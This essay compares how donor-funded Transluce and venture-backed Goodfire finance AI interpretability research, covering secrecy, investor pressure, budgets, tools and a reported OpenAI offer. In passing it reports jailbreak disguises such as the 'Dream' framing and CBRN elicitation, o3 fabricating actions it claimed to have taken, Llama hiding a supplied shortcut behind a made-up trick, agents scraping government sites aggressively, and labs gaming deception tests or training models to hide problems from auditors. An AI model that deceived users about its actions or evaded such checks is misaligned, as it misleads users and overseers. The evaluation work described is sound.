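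The need to hire researchers also limits secrecy. Stern found that scientists accept lower pay in jobs that encourage them to publish, so a company that forbids publishing has to pay more or settle for weaker candidates. This matters when a startup is competing with frontier labs for a small number of well-known researchers. The pressure is weaker when employees hold shares that would lose value if a rival copied the method.

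Secrecy probably does more damage in interpretability than in drug development. A drug company can hide how it found a molecule, but regulators still require trials before approving it. No regulator tests whether a feature labelled "deception" tracks deception, so outsiders who can't run the method themselves mostly have to trust the company's claims.

A company that publishes many papers may still be keeping its most valuable methods secret. If it were doing so for commercial reasons, it would release full details and code for methods it doesn't sell and describe the ones it sells only vaguely. A company holding back results mainly for safety, the reason McGrath gives, would instead publish its harmless methods even when they were making money, and it might let trusted outsiders examine the dangerous ones in private.

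### Claims that help raise money

Investors can't easily check interpretability research, so a founder can impress them by doing better work or by describing the same work more generously. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Their model implies that employers should offer weaker rewards when workers can manipulate the measure of their performance. Venture investors can't do this very well, because they invest for the chance of an enormous reward.

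Most exaggeration by a startup would be mild and wouldn't involve lying. A paper might report that a method worked on one model under certain conditions, the announcement might leave out the conditions, and a founder might then tell an interviewer that the problem is basically solved. Bold claims are also less risky for a venture fund than for the field, because the fund invests in many companies. If one company out of thirty promises too much, the fund can still do well, but other researchers may have spent years building on that company's results.

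One could test whether money is the cause by checking whether a company's announcements differ more from its technical papers around funding rounds. A better test is to compare the company's claims with the results outsiders get when they repeat the work. A few failures would mean little, because honest researchers are sometimes wrong. But if the errors nearly always made the company look better, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

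Academics and nonprofits also exaggerate, because attention brings them jobs and grants. Aghion and colleagues asked whether rewarding scientists for citations focuses them on the right projects or just produces fads, but left the question for later research. The early excitement about feature maps was something like a fad. It began before Goodfire existed, so Goodfire's investors can't have caused it, although some of the researchers involved worked at frontier labs, which have their own investors.

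That episode is good evidence that donor funding would not end hype in the field. But researchers were able to correct the exaggeration because they could compare the published maps. Exaggeration is much more dangerous when a company keeps its method secret, because nobody outside the company can check it.

### Deadlines set by the next round

Goodfire raised its Series A eight months after its seed round, and its Series B ten months after that. A startup usually spends more than it earns and has to raise more money before it runs out, so its researchers have a strong reason to finish something impressive before the next round. They may skip slower work, such as repeating an experiment on a second model or trying to explain why a method failed in some cases.

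Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed a similar problem in home renovation. Homeowners hate delays, but their contracts rarely reward a builder for finishing on time. The economists argue that such a bonus would encourage careless work, because a homeowner can easily see whether the job is late but can't measure the builder's attention to detail. Contracts for commercial buildings often include these bonuses, because the work is more standardised and the buyer can specify and check its quality.

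By the same reasoning, a deadline should do little harm to a probe that flags private data, since the company can test it on labelled examples before delivery. A deadline could do a lot of harm to a claim about how a network reasons, because careless and careful versions may look equally convincing when announced. If a company kept announcing big results just before its funding rounds and issuing corrections afterwards, investors' deadlines would be a likely cause. But two rounds since the seed are far too few to establish a pattern.

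Haste has other causes too. AI models change so quickly that a three-year study may describe a system nobody uses any more, and Ho would want speed even without investors. Donor-funded labs also have to show results before their grants run out. The fairest comparison would be with a nonprofit lab working on similar questions, to see which more often rechecks its old results.

The pressure may also change as a company ages. Aghion and colleagues extended their model to companies that leave scientists some freedom, as 3M and Google apparently did by giving certain employees a day a week for their own research. Managers have to spend effort to learn enough about a project to direct it, and that effort is more worthwhile when a large payoff is close. The model therefore predicts that a company will give its scientists a good deal of freedom early and less as the payoff approaches. If that is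 right, the freedom researchers have in a startup's first two years is a poor guide to how much they will have just before a sale or stock market listing.

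## The case for donor-funded public tools: Transluce

Patient investors would spare a research company many pressures, but it would still have to please its customers. If those customers are AI developers, the company has a reason not to embarrass them. Steinhardt and Schwettmann think the public needs tools that can check AI systems without depending on the developers' goodwill.

Transluce's founders argued in their October 2024 founding letter that AI has such large consequences that the public should have a say in how anyone decides whether a model is safe to release. They concluded that the tools for checking models should be open, meaning that outside experts can test whether the tools work, the public can influence them, and evaluators independent of AI companies can use them.

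Transluce planned to start with models that anyone can download, so that other researchers could examine its analyses and help improve them. Once experts had vetted its tools, Transluce would take them to frontier labs and governments to bring private safety assessments up to the public standard.

This argument is about the companies that build AI, so a startup could still be the outside checker. Ho had also imagined open-source interpretability tools, with businesses paying for support. The case for donations also depends on the claim that much of the benefit of oversight goes to people who will never pay for it. If an evaluator discovers that a popular chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm, the chatbot's users and their families gain most. The developer could afford to pay for the discovery but might prefer that nobody published it. In its later appeal to donors, Transluce said it used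 philanthropic funding so that it could design its technology openly and in the public interest.

Open tools alone don't remove the conflict of interest. The pre-release safety analysis of Anthropic's Claude 4 used Docent, Transluce's software for studying AI agents. Docent may well have improved that analysis, but a developer using a public tool on its own model can still choose what to look for and what to report.

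A commenter under the founding letter warned that people will learn to game any measure they can get hold of, and pointed out that an evaluator who runs a test as a service at least knows how many attempts a lab has made. Suppose a lab downloads a public test for deception, fails it 39 times, adjusts the model after each failure and passes on the 40th attempt. It can then publish the pass, and nobody outside the lab will know about the failures.

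Transluce could publish its software and keep particular test questions secret. Tools that search for new failures each time are also harder to game than a fixed list of questions. But a lab could train its model against a public search tool, so outsiders would still need to run their own tests on the finished model. If they can't download it, the lab has to give them access.

### What the tools do

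Most of Transluce's tools use AI to study AI. The founders were applying the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods that use a lot of data and computing power have tended to beat methods that experts design by hand. AI systems produce more data about themselves than people can read, including activations, answers and records of what agents did, but developers can train other models on this data.

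One of Transluce's first tools, released in October 2024, writes descriptions of neurons. It collects the passages of text that activate a neuron most strongly, and a language model describes what they have in common. To score the description, a second model uses it to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to new passages. If the description is "names of fish" and the neuron also responds strongly to birds, the predictions will be wrong and the score will be low. At the same time, Transluce released Monitor, an interface where a person can see which features are active while a model answers and then steer them.

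Investigator agents are models that study behaviour from the outside, by writing prompts in search of a behaviour the user has described. The behaviours that matter most may be rare. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation in 100,000, a tester who tries 10,000 ordinary conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. The usual way to train an agent is to reward each success, but successes are so rare here that the agent has almost nothing to learn from.

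Transluce's researchers dealt with this by estimating a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's answers fit a description of the behaviour. They called it the propensity bound and used it to guide the agents. 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, the maths video channel's page introducing the lab to job seekers, says the agents found open models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. Grant Sanderson, who runs the channel, adds there that people with the skills for such problems usually go to the frontier labs. Transluce says it regularly competes with top labs for staff and wins, which is some evidence against Ho's view that companies are needed to attract such people.

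Docent searches for patterns in transcripts, the records of what an AI agent did during a task. In Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), the Docent team investigated why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on a test of computer tasks. The team reran the test and found a gap of 11.4 points, then used Docent to compare one model's failed attempts with the other's successful attempts at the same task.

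The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its attempts, against 29% for the older one, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one was 7 points ahead. This doesn't prove that the newer model is better overall, because leaving out the other tasks probably removes many of the longest ones, but it does show that the original score was a poor guide to what had gone wrong.

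The AI that analyses the transcripts can make mistakes too. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warned that coding agents may misread data, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that fit a misleading story. To address this, the team had the agent write its analysis as a series of steps that a person can check in a web interface. This is in the spirit of the founding letter, since outsiders need to be able to check the tool as well as the model.

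Docent doesn't need a model's activations, so it isn't an interpretability tool, even though it is now Transluce's main product.

### A model trained to explain another model

Transluce also trains models to put activations into words. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions in plain English about what is going on inside a model. The researchers tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model that Meta released for anyone to download.

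Their system has two parts. An encoder takes the activations from a middle layer of Llama and measures how strongly each of 32,768 concepts is present. For each token (a word or part of a word), it keeps only the 16 strongest. A decoder, a copy of Llama with some extra trained adjustments, receives these concepts and a question and produces an answer. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it must pick out concepts useful for many different questions. The decoder works from these concepts without access to the original activations, so a person who doubts an answer can inspect the short list of concepts behind it.

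Most of the training needed no labelled examples because the decoder learned by predicting real web text. Huang and colleagues cut passages into three stretches of 16 tokens. Llama processed the first two, the encoder compressed the activations from the second, and the decoder had to predict the third. After 72 million tokens, the researchers trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as whether the person was married.

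They then tested the system on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to give information it would normally refuse. They took 50 harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb, and disguised each in three ways. One disguise, called Dream, presented the instructions as part of a dream. The decoder received activations from the prompt alone and had to describe what the model was processing.

On Dream, the decoder identified the harmful action 50% of the time. All the other methods, including asking Llama itself, succeeded less than 30% of the time. But on the most complicated disguise, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the system's success rate. The limit makes the answers easy to check, so in this case the checkable version missed much of what the activations contained.

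In another test, Huang and colleagues asked Llama for large prime numbers, such as the 9,950th, and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to describe a made-up mathematical trick. The decoder was much better at revealing the hint, though the version without the limit again did best, closely followed by an older method that also had no such limit.

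The concept lists can help check a surprising answer. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually mentioned the user's safety, but about half the time the decoder's explanation was legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. That description also mentioned full stops, so the concept may be active in plenty of harmless conversations too.

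A second example is more convincing. Llama often outputs that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder's account of Llama's processing sometimes mentioned times and dates. Concepts related to dates were active in over 90% of these cases. Earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates, which is separate evidence that Llama uses this information.

Huang and colleagues also compared their encoder with sparse autoencoders trained on the same text. With enough training, autoencoders that kept 50 concepts per token overtook the encoder on measures of how easy the concepts were to interpret. The autoencoders were also better at picking out concepts the researchers had planted in Llama's activations. The researchers report that the encoder's scores levelled off as training data increased, and they conclude that ordinary autoencoders may still be the best way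 to build a list of concepts.

A startup using a new method to raise money would have some reason to leave these comparisons out. Transluce published them one day after it launched a fundraising campaign, and it let the public try the trained model. Supporters of donor funding would predict this behaviour, though one candid paper doesn't prove that donor funding makes researchers candid.

### From internals to behaviour

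Transluce's work has since moved away from the inside of models. Its dated list of publications, *Research*, has ten research reports from 2024 and 2025. Judging by their titles, six were about models' internals and four about behaviour. The list has 16 entries for 2026 up to early November, and only one title clearly refers to internals. That report, from August, is about scaling up models that interpret activations so that they work on systems with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

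This count exaggerates the change. Three of the 2026 entries are blog posts by volunteers, and a few others describe general plans for training models to oversee other models, which could include work on internals. A list of titles also doesn't show how researchers spent their time. Still, the change of emphasis is too large to result only from how one sorts the titles. Six of the 2026 entries are evaluations, and five investigate incidents in which AI agents misbehaved on the public internet.

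Transluce's focus on behaviour probably owes something to its users. By the time of its fundraising appeal, more than 25 organisations had used Docent, and most of them needed to know what their agents were doing. Limited access to models also mattered. A commenter under the founding letter asked how Transluce's tools could work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, since outsiders couldn't download either model. An investigator agent can test such a model by sending it prompts, but Monitor needs the model's activations, which outsiders can't get. An outside lab that wants to examine the most widely used models will therefore study mostly their behaviour, whoever funds it.

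The evidence that donors caused the change is weaker. Transluce told them in the appeal that it would spend some of their money on risks of acute public concern, including mental health and child safety. In August 2026, it announced a mental health evaluation. Donors may have wanted this work, or Transluce may have chosen it first and then looked for donors to fund it. The investigations of rogue agents have a simpler explanation, since the agents' activity had become a public problem. In September, Transluce reported finding agents that appeared to have used aggressive techniques to get data from American and Canadian government websites.

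Transluce has no investors, so investor pressure cannot explain its move from internals to behaviour. If Goodfire's researchers had made the same move, sceptics would probably have blamed the company's investors. The move may even have been sensible, because outsiders can check a claim about behaviour by repeating the test, while claims about internals are harder to confirm.

### The budget

Transluce launched its end-of-year fundraiser on 17 December 2025 with a target of $11 million "for this year", which probably meant 2026, given the date. It hoped to raise $2 million of this through Manifund, a website where people can donate to individual projects. The whole target was less than a tenth of what Goodfire raised in its Series B two months later.

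The appeal gave a rough breakdown of how Transluce would spend the money. The dollar amounts below assume it raised the full $11 million.

| Purpose | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding existing research, with more engineers and ten times the computing budget | 60% | $6.6 million |
| Evaluating new models and risks of acute public concern | 15% | $1.65 million |
| Governance and public accountability | 10% | $1.1 million |
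| New research, such as failures involving several AI systems | 10% | $1.1 million |
| Overhead, such as office and legal costs | 5% | $550,000 |

The first row shows why the bitter lesson is a problem for a donor-funded lab. If the best way to understand AI is to train other models on huge amounts of data, progress depends on computing power, which such a lab may struggle to afford. Ho's argument that donors limit a nonprofit's growth is especially strong here. Transluce acknowledged a similar risk in the appeal, where it said one way it might fail was by building a good system for overseeing AI but not keeping up with AI's development.

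It isn't clear how much Transluce raised. In June 2026, Manifund showed four donations of $10,000 and one of $250, a total of $40,250, or about 2% of the $2 million Transluce had hoped to raise there. But Transluce was also asking other donors directly, and a single large gift could easily have exceeded the Manifund total. It has kept publishing through 2026.

American charities have to make their tax returns public, and Transluce's would show the real totals. It is registered as Clarity AI Research Inc., but no returns under that name were easy to find online in November 2026. A charity whose financial year ends in December can get an extension until the following November, so the 2025 figures may take a while to appear.

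If Transluce's funding had already reached the target of $11 million a year in December 2025, the 20% it earned would have been $2.2 million. The true figure was probably lower, because the target was meant to pay for a much larger organisation. With a budget of $5 million, for example, it would have earned $1 million.

Transluce intends to rely only partly on donations. It told donors that in the short term their money would give it time to grow its earned revenue into "a sustainable business". In the long term, donations would subsidise public service work and let it put the public interest first "even when commercial incentives diverge". Transluce therefore partly agrees with Ho that an organisation should live on what it sells, but it would use donations when the most valuable work has no buyer.

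### Who uses the tools and who pays

Most of the organisations that Transluce names in the appeal use Docent, but the appeal doesn't say which of them, if any, paid for it. The users include the AI developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines, and the safety organisations METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Palisade. The investment firm Bridgewater Associates and researchers at Princeton have also used it.

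Transluce's earned revenue apparently didn't come from the frontier labs. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated in November 2026, Transluce received no revenue directly from AI developers in 2025 and had still carried out no paid evaluations. The policy counts both Anthropic and Google, which owns DeepMind, as AI developers. The appeal identifies one likely source, a contract to provide technical expertise to the European Union's AI Office, but gives no amount. The rest presumably came from businesses and other organisations outside the frontier labs.

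This makes it hard to test whether donations protect Transluce from commercial pressure. The best example of its independence is its work on OpenAI's o3, which it tested before release. In April 2025, Transluce reported that o3 persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. According to the appeal, this report got more views on social media than OpenAI's own announcement of the model. Transluce published it even though OpenAI might have refused it access in future. But OpenAI wasn't a paying client, so Transluce had no revenue from it to lose. OpenAI gave Transluce access to its internal models in November 2026, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship.

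A harder test will come if a frontier lab becomes an important customer. The policy allows Transluce to sell services and products to AI developers, but it must disclose what share of its revenue comes from them and which evaluations were paid for. Even without shareholders pressing for a sale, a nonprofit that relied mostly on customers to pay its salaries could experience the drift towards the product that Hobbhahn described.

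Docent also has a free competitor. In October 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, released an open-source tool that turns the transcript of an agent's work into an interactive report. AISI's *Transect* (2026) describes much the same problem that Docent addresses, which is that a final score reveals little about what an agent did. Transect will probably make it harder to charge for Docent, at least for simple uses, but it is good for the public because evaluators now have another tool they can inspect. It also shows that taxpayers, like donors, can fund public tools as an alternative to investors.

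For now, Transluce depends more on donors than on customers, and many of the donors work for the companies it studies. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. If the 20% figure for earned revenue is a share of the same total, about 42% came from other donors. The policy counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so a donor who had left Anthropic but still owned its shares would be included in the 42%.

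The policy doesn't give the number of donors. If the 32% came from fifty people, Transluce could withstand losing a few of them, but if it came from two, losing either could force it to cut staff. These donors' wealth may also depend heavily on Anthropic's value, so a fall in that value could reduce their donations just when outside scrutiny of the company is most useful.

Employees' donations to Transluce differ from a company buying influence, because the employees gave their own money without restrictions, and some probably gave because they think their employer needs outside scrutiny. Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind both praised Transluce's research under the appeal. They know the field well, but they also belong to the community that Transluce is supposed to check.

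Transluce has published findings that its donors' employers must have disliked. Besides the o3 report, it found ways to get every frontier system it tested to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But a fault that all the tested systems share doesn't hurt any one company very much. A report that made Anthropic look much worse than its competitors would put a third of Transluce's revenue at risk, so publishing one promptly and prominently would be better evidence of independence than anything Transluce has done so far.

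## Goodfire's funding rounds and who is expected to pay

Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from employees of AI companies. Goodfire has published nothing similar, and its revenue is not public. Any account of who will eventually pay for its research has to rely on its funding rounds, its prices and what its founders and investors have said.

### Three rounds in eighteen months

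Goodfire has raised $207 million from investors.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation | What Goodfire said it was building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Not public | Tools for developers to debug and edit models |
| Series A | April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | $200 million | Ember, a platform for reading and steering models |
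| Series B | February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | $1.25 billion | A "model design environment", also used for scientific discovery |

The $200 million valuation comes from Contrary Research, and the other figures come from Goodfire's own announcements. There is no sign of a newer round. The conference organiser AI Engineer last checked its company profile in *AI interpretability and model research tools* on 27 August 2026, and the profile still listed the Series B as the latest round. In November, IT之家 still compared OpenAI's reported offer with the February valuation.

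Goodfire's expected customers changed from round to round. In 2024 they were software developers. Lightspeed's Nnamdi Iregbulem told Deng that Goodfire's tools would be a "fundamental primitive in AI development", meaning a basic component that other software builds on. The tools would save developers money on retraining models and on rewriting prompts by trial and error. As evidence of demand, Deng cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence of unintended model behaviour. The survey does not show that these businesses would pay for Goodfire's tools.

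By the Series A, the expected customers were large businesses. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures said the company would help enterprises understand and control their AI systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a non-commercial reason, calling mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making models understandable and steerable. Goodfire also promised "targeted initiatives with frontier model developers".

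The Series B announcement quotes Ho but none of the investors. In it, Goodfire described two uses for its platform, designing models and learning new science from them, and said it was starting to put more effort into training. It was looking for "a few select design partners", a very different plan from selling a basic component to every developer.

Work-Bench, a venture firm that also invested in the seed round and the Series A, wrote separately that its decision to invest was "rooted in community & long-term conviction". It had known Ho for more than eight years and had backed RippleMatch. It expected the new money to pay for research, the next version of the product, and partnerships in AI agents and the life sciences. Work-Bench praised the research and the names of Goodfire's partners but gave no sales figures. A firm wouldn't publish its financial analysis in a congratulatory post,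 and B Capital may well have seen Goodfire's accounts. Still, Work-Bench's explanation suggests that some early investors invested mainly because they trusted the founders to find a business.

Ho's supporters could say that Goodfire changed its product because it learned what customers wanted, while a sceptic could say that it needed a bigger market to justify a higher valuation in each round. Public sales figures for each product would help settle this by showing whether Goodfire moved on from products that were selling.

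### What the investors need

Simple arithmetic shows how large the business would have to become. The figures are illustrative and ignore shares set aside for employees and any special terms the investors negotiated.

The 12% figure for the Series B investors' stake assumes that the $1.25 billion valuation includes their new money, as such valuations usually do. On the same assumption, the Series A investors bought 25% of the company for $50 million. The new shares issued in the Series B reduced their stake to 22%, which was worth $275 million on paper, 5.5 times what they had paid ten months earlier.

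A Series B investor who wants ten times the original investment needs Goodfire to be worth $12.5 billion. That figure ignores dilution, which reduces each holder's share when a company issues new shares. If later rounds sold another 30% of the company, a 12% stake would shrink to 8.4%, and the required valuation would rise to about $17.9 billion.

To sell for $12.5 billion, Goodfire would need annual revenue of $1.25 billion if a buyer paid ten times revenue, or $625 million if a buyer paid twenty times.

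Goodfire can't easily earn such sums at Ember's listed prices. Contrary Research reported in August 2025 that Goodfire charged $0.35 per million tokens for a small model and $1.90 for a large one. To earn $100 million in a year, Goodfire would have to process about 53 trillion tokens at the higher price or 286 trillion at the lower one.

Goodfire also limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer who ran Ember at that limit continuously for a year would use about 26 billion tokens and pay just under $50,000. Goodfire would need about 2,000 such customers to earn $100 million a year, before paying for computing, though it could raise the limit for large customers. Contrary Research also reported that the number of tokens was nearly tripling every month. That rate can't have lasted long, because tripling every month for a year would mean growth of more than 500,000-fold. The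 users it mentioned were hundreds of researchers doing experiments.

Goodfire's seven-figure contracts make large revenues much more plausible. A hundred customers paying $1 million a year, or twenty paying $5 million, would bring in $100 million. But such customers expect a lot of attention, and Goodfire had only about 40 employees in March 2026. If each new contract requires more researchers, revenue can't grow much faster than the staff, and investors usually pay a lower multiple for a business like that than for software customers can buy and use without much help.

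### Whether frontier labs would be good customers

Soon after the Series B, a critic of Goodfire argued with McGrath online about where the profits would come from. The critic thought investors must have a way to profit in mind, and that only frontier model training involved enough money. The critic worried about Goodfire's interest in training because models might learn to hide problems from the tools that auditors need.

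The critic thought the investors were counting on more than $1.2 billion in future profits. A valuation of $1.25 billion should imply roughly that much, if one adds up the company's lifetime profits and discounts the later ones. But early investors can do well even if Goodfire never earns those profits itself, because a larger company may buy it for its staff or methods.

McGrath replied that the frontier labs were highly unlikely to be among Goodfire's main customers, because commercially they were "terrible customers". He said the market was close to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. There are several frontier labs, but McGrath expected any lab that bought a training method to demand exclusive rights to it. Goodfire would then have one customer and no rival bidder to keep the price up.

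Suppose three labs would each pay $60 million for a method. A lab that wanted it exclusively would have to offer Goodfire more than $180 million to turn the others away. But if the lab's own researchers could build something similar for $80 million, it would do that instead. McGrath's next point was that a bigger deal gives a lab more reason to cut Goodfire out, and that interpretability is close to what the labs already do well.

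He also thought that good methods would probably require major changes to a lab's training software. Goodfire could hardly help make those changes without revealing how the method worked, and the lab might then no longer need Goodfire. A contract could forbid copying, but Goodfire would struggle to detect a breach inside another company's secret training run.

The critic replied that an acquisition avoids most of these problems. A lab that buys the whole company gets the method, the researchers and the exclusive rights at once, and Goodfire no longer has a secret to protect. The critic said that building a machine-learning business to sell to a frontier company had worked pretty well so far, and expected a lab to use Goodfire's products or partner with it for a time before a sale.

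The critic also doubted that the changes to training would be that hard. In the later stages of training, a lab could run a probe on a model's activations and add the score to the model's reward. In a related discussion, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind at first predicted that using a model's internals in training would be a massive pain for a frontier lab, but then conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying". The lab would have to run the probe while the model was writing its answers, or run the finished answers through the model again. He still thought a lab would bother only for a significant gain, since mistakes in a large training run are very expensive. Another participant estimated that the change would take a few days at most.

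If the job takes only a few days, McGrath's worry about revealing the method becomes less serious, because Goodfire might not have to work so closely with the lab, but copying becomes a bigger concern. A lab won't pay hundreds of millions of dollars for something its own engineers can add in a week, unless the hard part is knowing what the probe should measure. In that case, it may prefer to hire the people who know. An easy method therefore makes an acquisition more attractive relative to licensing, which supports the critic's prediction more than the idea that labs would become ordinary customers.

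### Why Goodfire did not rule the labs out

McGrath asked why Goodfire didn't promise never to sell to leading labs. He answered that it might want to sell them tools for monitoring models in use, which he considered almost certainly harmless. He said it might also have methods that helped with alignment and made models only slightly more capable, such as ways to adjust a model's behaviour from written feedback.

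McGrath's other reason was more about Goodfire's mission. If the company found an alignment method that met its high standards, the method would be useless unless somebody applied it to the models that mattered. He admitted that he had not yet worked out how this would happen. The labs might be poor customers for the commercial reasons he gave, but on this view Goodfire must eventually work with them even if it makes little money from it.

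McGrath promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence, and was surprised that he needed to. The critic welcomed the promise but asked how Goodfire could keep it while serving labs that openly planned to build such a system within two or three years. McGrath replied that these labs were unlikely customers. That leaves open what the promise would forbid if one of them became a customer. It might forbid Goodfire only from building such a system itself, or also from monitoring a lab's training run.

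Another participant in the discussion thought that training with interpretability was just one of several directions at Goodfire and not crucial to its profits, and McGrath confirmed this. The critic was not convinced, having heard from people who had worked with Goodfire or knew employees well that this kind of training was quite crucial to its sales pitches. Outsiders can't check these private accounts. Goodfire's public statements fit both views, since training is part of one of the two uses it described at the Series B.

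Nanda was also somewhat confused about the investors' reasoning, but he could think of other explanations. Reliable scientific discoveries might be lucrative. Interpretability might have a very valuable undiscovered use, most likely for companies that train their own models or adapt open ones. Or investors might be speculating on an exciting field without much of a business plan. He thought many of them had been impressed by Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic steered its model into bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every conversation. He would have guessed that a Series B was too late for such speculation, but he wasn't sure.

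Such speculation can be reasonable. An investor who gives Goodfire a 20% chance of reaching $12.5 billion and an 80% chance of becoming worthless expects, on average, to double their money, ignoring dilution. The investor doesn't need to know which product will succeed, but the one that does will greatly affect the research, because a company that sells discoveries in biology will study different things from one that sells monitoring to OpenAI.

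### OpenAI's offer

Events in 2026 supported the critic more than McGrath. According to The Information, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand that summer's security breaches. IT之家 relayed that one OpenAI executive had suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making another commercial arrangement.

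This was about four times the February valuation, so the Series B investors would have made a good profit but fallen well short of a tenfold return. The Series A investors' 22% would have been worth $1.1 billion, or 22 times what they paid. Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and several other firms invested in both rounds, which narrows the difference between the groups. But a firm that made most of its investment early has much more reason to accept such an offer than one that first invested in February.

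Goodfire's managers chose to stay independent instead. If the company could only reach $12.5 billion or become worthless, staying independent would be the better bet only if the chance of success were above 40%. Many outcomes in between are possible, so the real threshold is less clear, but the managers must have been quite confident.

OpenAI may have wanted Goodfire's people more than its products. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata. Cammarata praised the team as an outside researcher when Goodfire announced its seed round, and he later joined it. If his ideas were a large part of the attraction, the offer is weak evidence of how much Goodfire could earn from customers.

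The managers reportedly hoped to sell to several AI developers. That is hard to reconcile with McGrath's view, nine months earlier, that the leading labs were terrible customers. They may have been thinking mostly of smaller developers. They may also have concluded that the breaches had made the labs more willing to pay for monitoring, which McGrath had always been open to selling.

Monitoring avoids some of his objections. A lab that buys a training method hopes to get ahead of its competitors, so it wants to keep the method to itself. It has less reason to stop competitors from monitoring their own models. A lab can copy a monitoring tool, but if regulators or the public want an independent opinion, the lab has to get it from someone outside.

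It isn't clear that Goodfire is selling OpenAI an independent opinion. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organisations that would independently evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI, though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found the details of Goodfire's role the vaguest of the four and questioned what "deep access" meant.

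Nobody seems to have reported whether OpenAI is paying for this work. If OpenAI is paying a lot, McGrath was too pessimistic about selling to frontier labs. If Goodfire is working for little or nothing, it may hope that a successful first project will bring in paying developers.

### Where the revenue might come from

Individual developers look like Goodfire's least promising source of revenue. They can use Ember without much help from Goodfire's staff, which is what software investors usually want, but at the listed prices they would have to use it on an enormous scale to bring in much revenue. They also have free alternatives, such as the interpretability software from the open research group EleutherAI.

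Given the size of Goodfire's contracts, businesses that want to monitor or improve their own models could plausibly bring it tens of millions of dollars a year. To earn much more, the company would probably need a product it could sell without assigning a team of researchers to each customer. Contrary Research expected the market for software that explains AI to grow from about $10 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2030. Revenue of $1.25 billion would be 5% of the 2030 figure, but the forecast covers a broad category, and much of the spending may go to products that don't examine a model's internals. Contrary Research counted a company that sells monitoring dashboards among Goodfire's competitors.

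Scientific discoveries could bring Goodfire its largest returns, though probably its slowest. Contrary Research suggested that Goodfire could help drug companies, in a market that Contrary expected to reach $8 billion to $10 billion by 2030. Goodfire would need at least an eighth of that market to earn $1.25 billion, so ordinary consulting fees wouldn't be enough and it would have to own part of what it discovered. Goodfire described its project with Mayo Clinic as a collaboration combining its interpretability work with the hospital group's medical expertise, but that description leaves out who pays whom and who would own a discovery. Any discovery would also need years of clinical testing before anyone could sell a drug or diagnostic test based on it, and a venture fund may not be able to wait that long.

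Frontier labs have the money, and at least some were interested in Goodfire's tools before OpenAI's breaches. Contrary Research reported in August 2025 that several frontier developers were already using Ember in their internal evaluations. But Anthropic has its own large interpretability effort and aims to detect most problems in its models reliably by 2027. If it succeeds, it will have less need for Goodfire, even though Amodei admires the work. Better prospects are labs with weaker interpretability teams and labs that need an outsider's opinion for political reasons. Either kind of demand could disappear quickly, since a lab can hire a team and political pressure can fade.

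An acquisition is so far the only route to a multibillion-dollar return with a reported price. Ho's argument that customers improve research would offer little reassurance in that case, because the money would come from a single buyer that might want the team for its own purposes. A sale would not be certain to reward the investors either. Contrary Research warned that large technology companies sometimes take a startup's best people through unusual deals without buying the company. A lab that mainly wanted Cammarata and a few colleagues could try to hire them for far less than $5 billion.

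## What Goodfire's customers have bought

Goodfire's first product let developers find concepts inside a language model and strengthen or weaken them. Less than two years later, the company was selling subscriptions to an AI agent that does interpretability research, as well as monitors that watch other agents for bad behaviour. Without sales figures, the best evidence of what customers want is which products Goodfire kept and which it replaced.

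### Ember

Goodfire announced Ember on 23 December 2024 (Balsam, Deng and colleagues, *Goodfire Ember*, 2024). Ember was an API, a service that a customer's software calls over the internet. Goodfire ran two of Meta's open Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on its own computers and used sparse autoencoders to translate their activations into features.

According to Contrary Research, a developer could find features in three ways. The simplest was to search the labels. With "contrastive search", the developer supplied two sets of example conversations, and Ember ranked the features that distinguished them. If the sets were 50 polite answers and 50 rude ones, a feature active in 45 of the polite answers and 5 of the rude ones would rank highly, while one active in 25 of each would not. Ember then re-ranked the results against a written description of the behaviour, which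 should stop a feature for long answers from ranking first only because the polite answers were longer. With "auto steer", the developer only described the behaviour, and Ember selected the features and how far to adjust each one.

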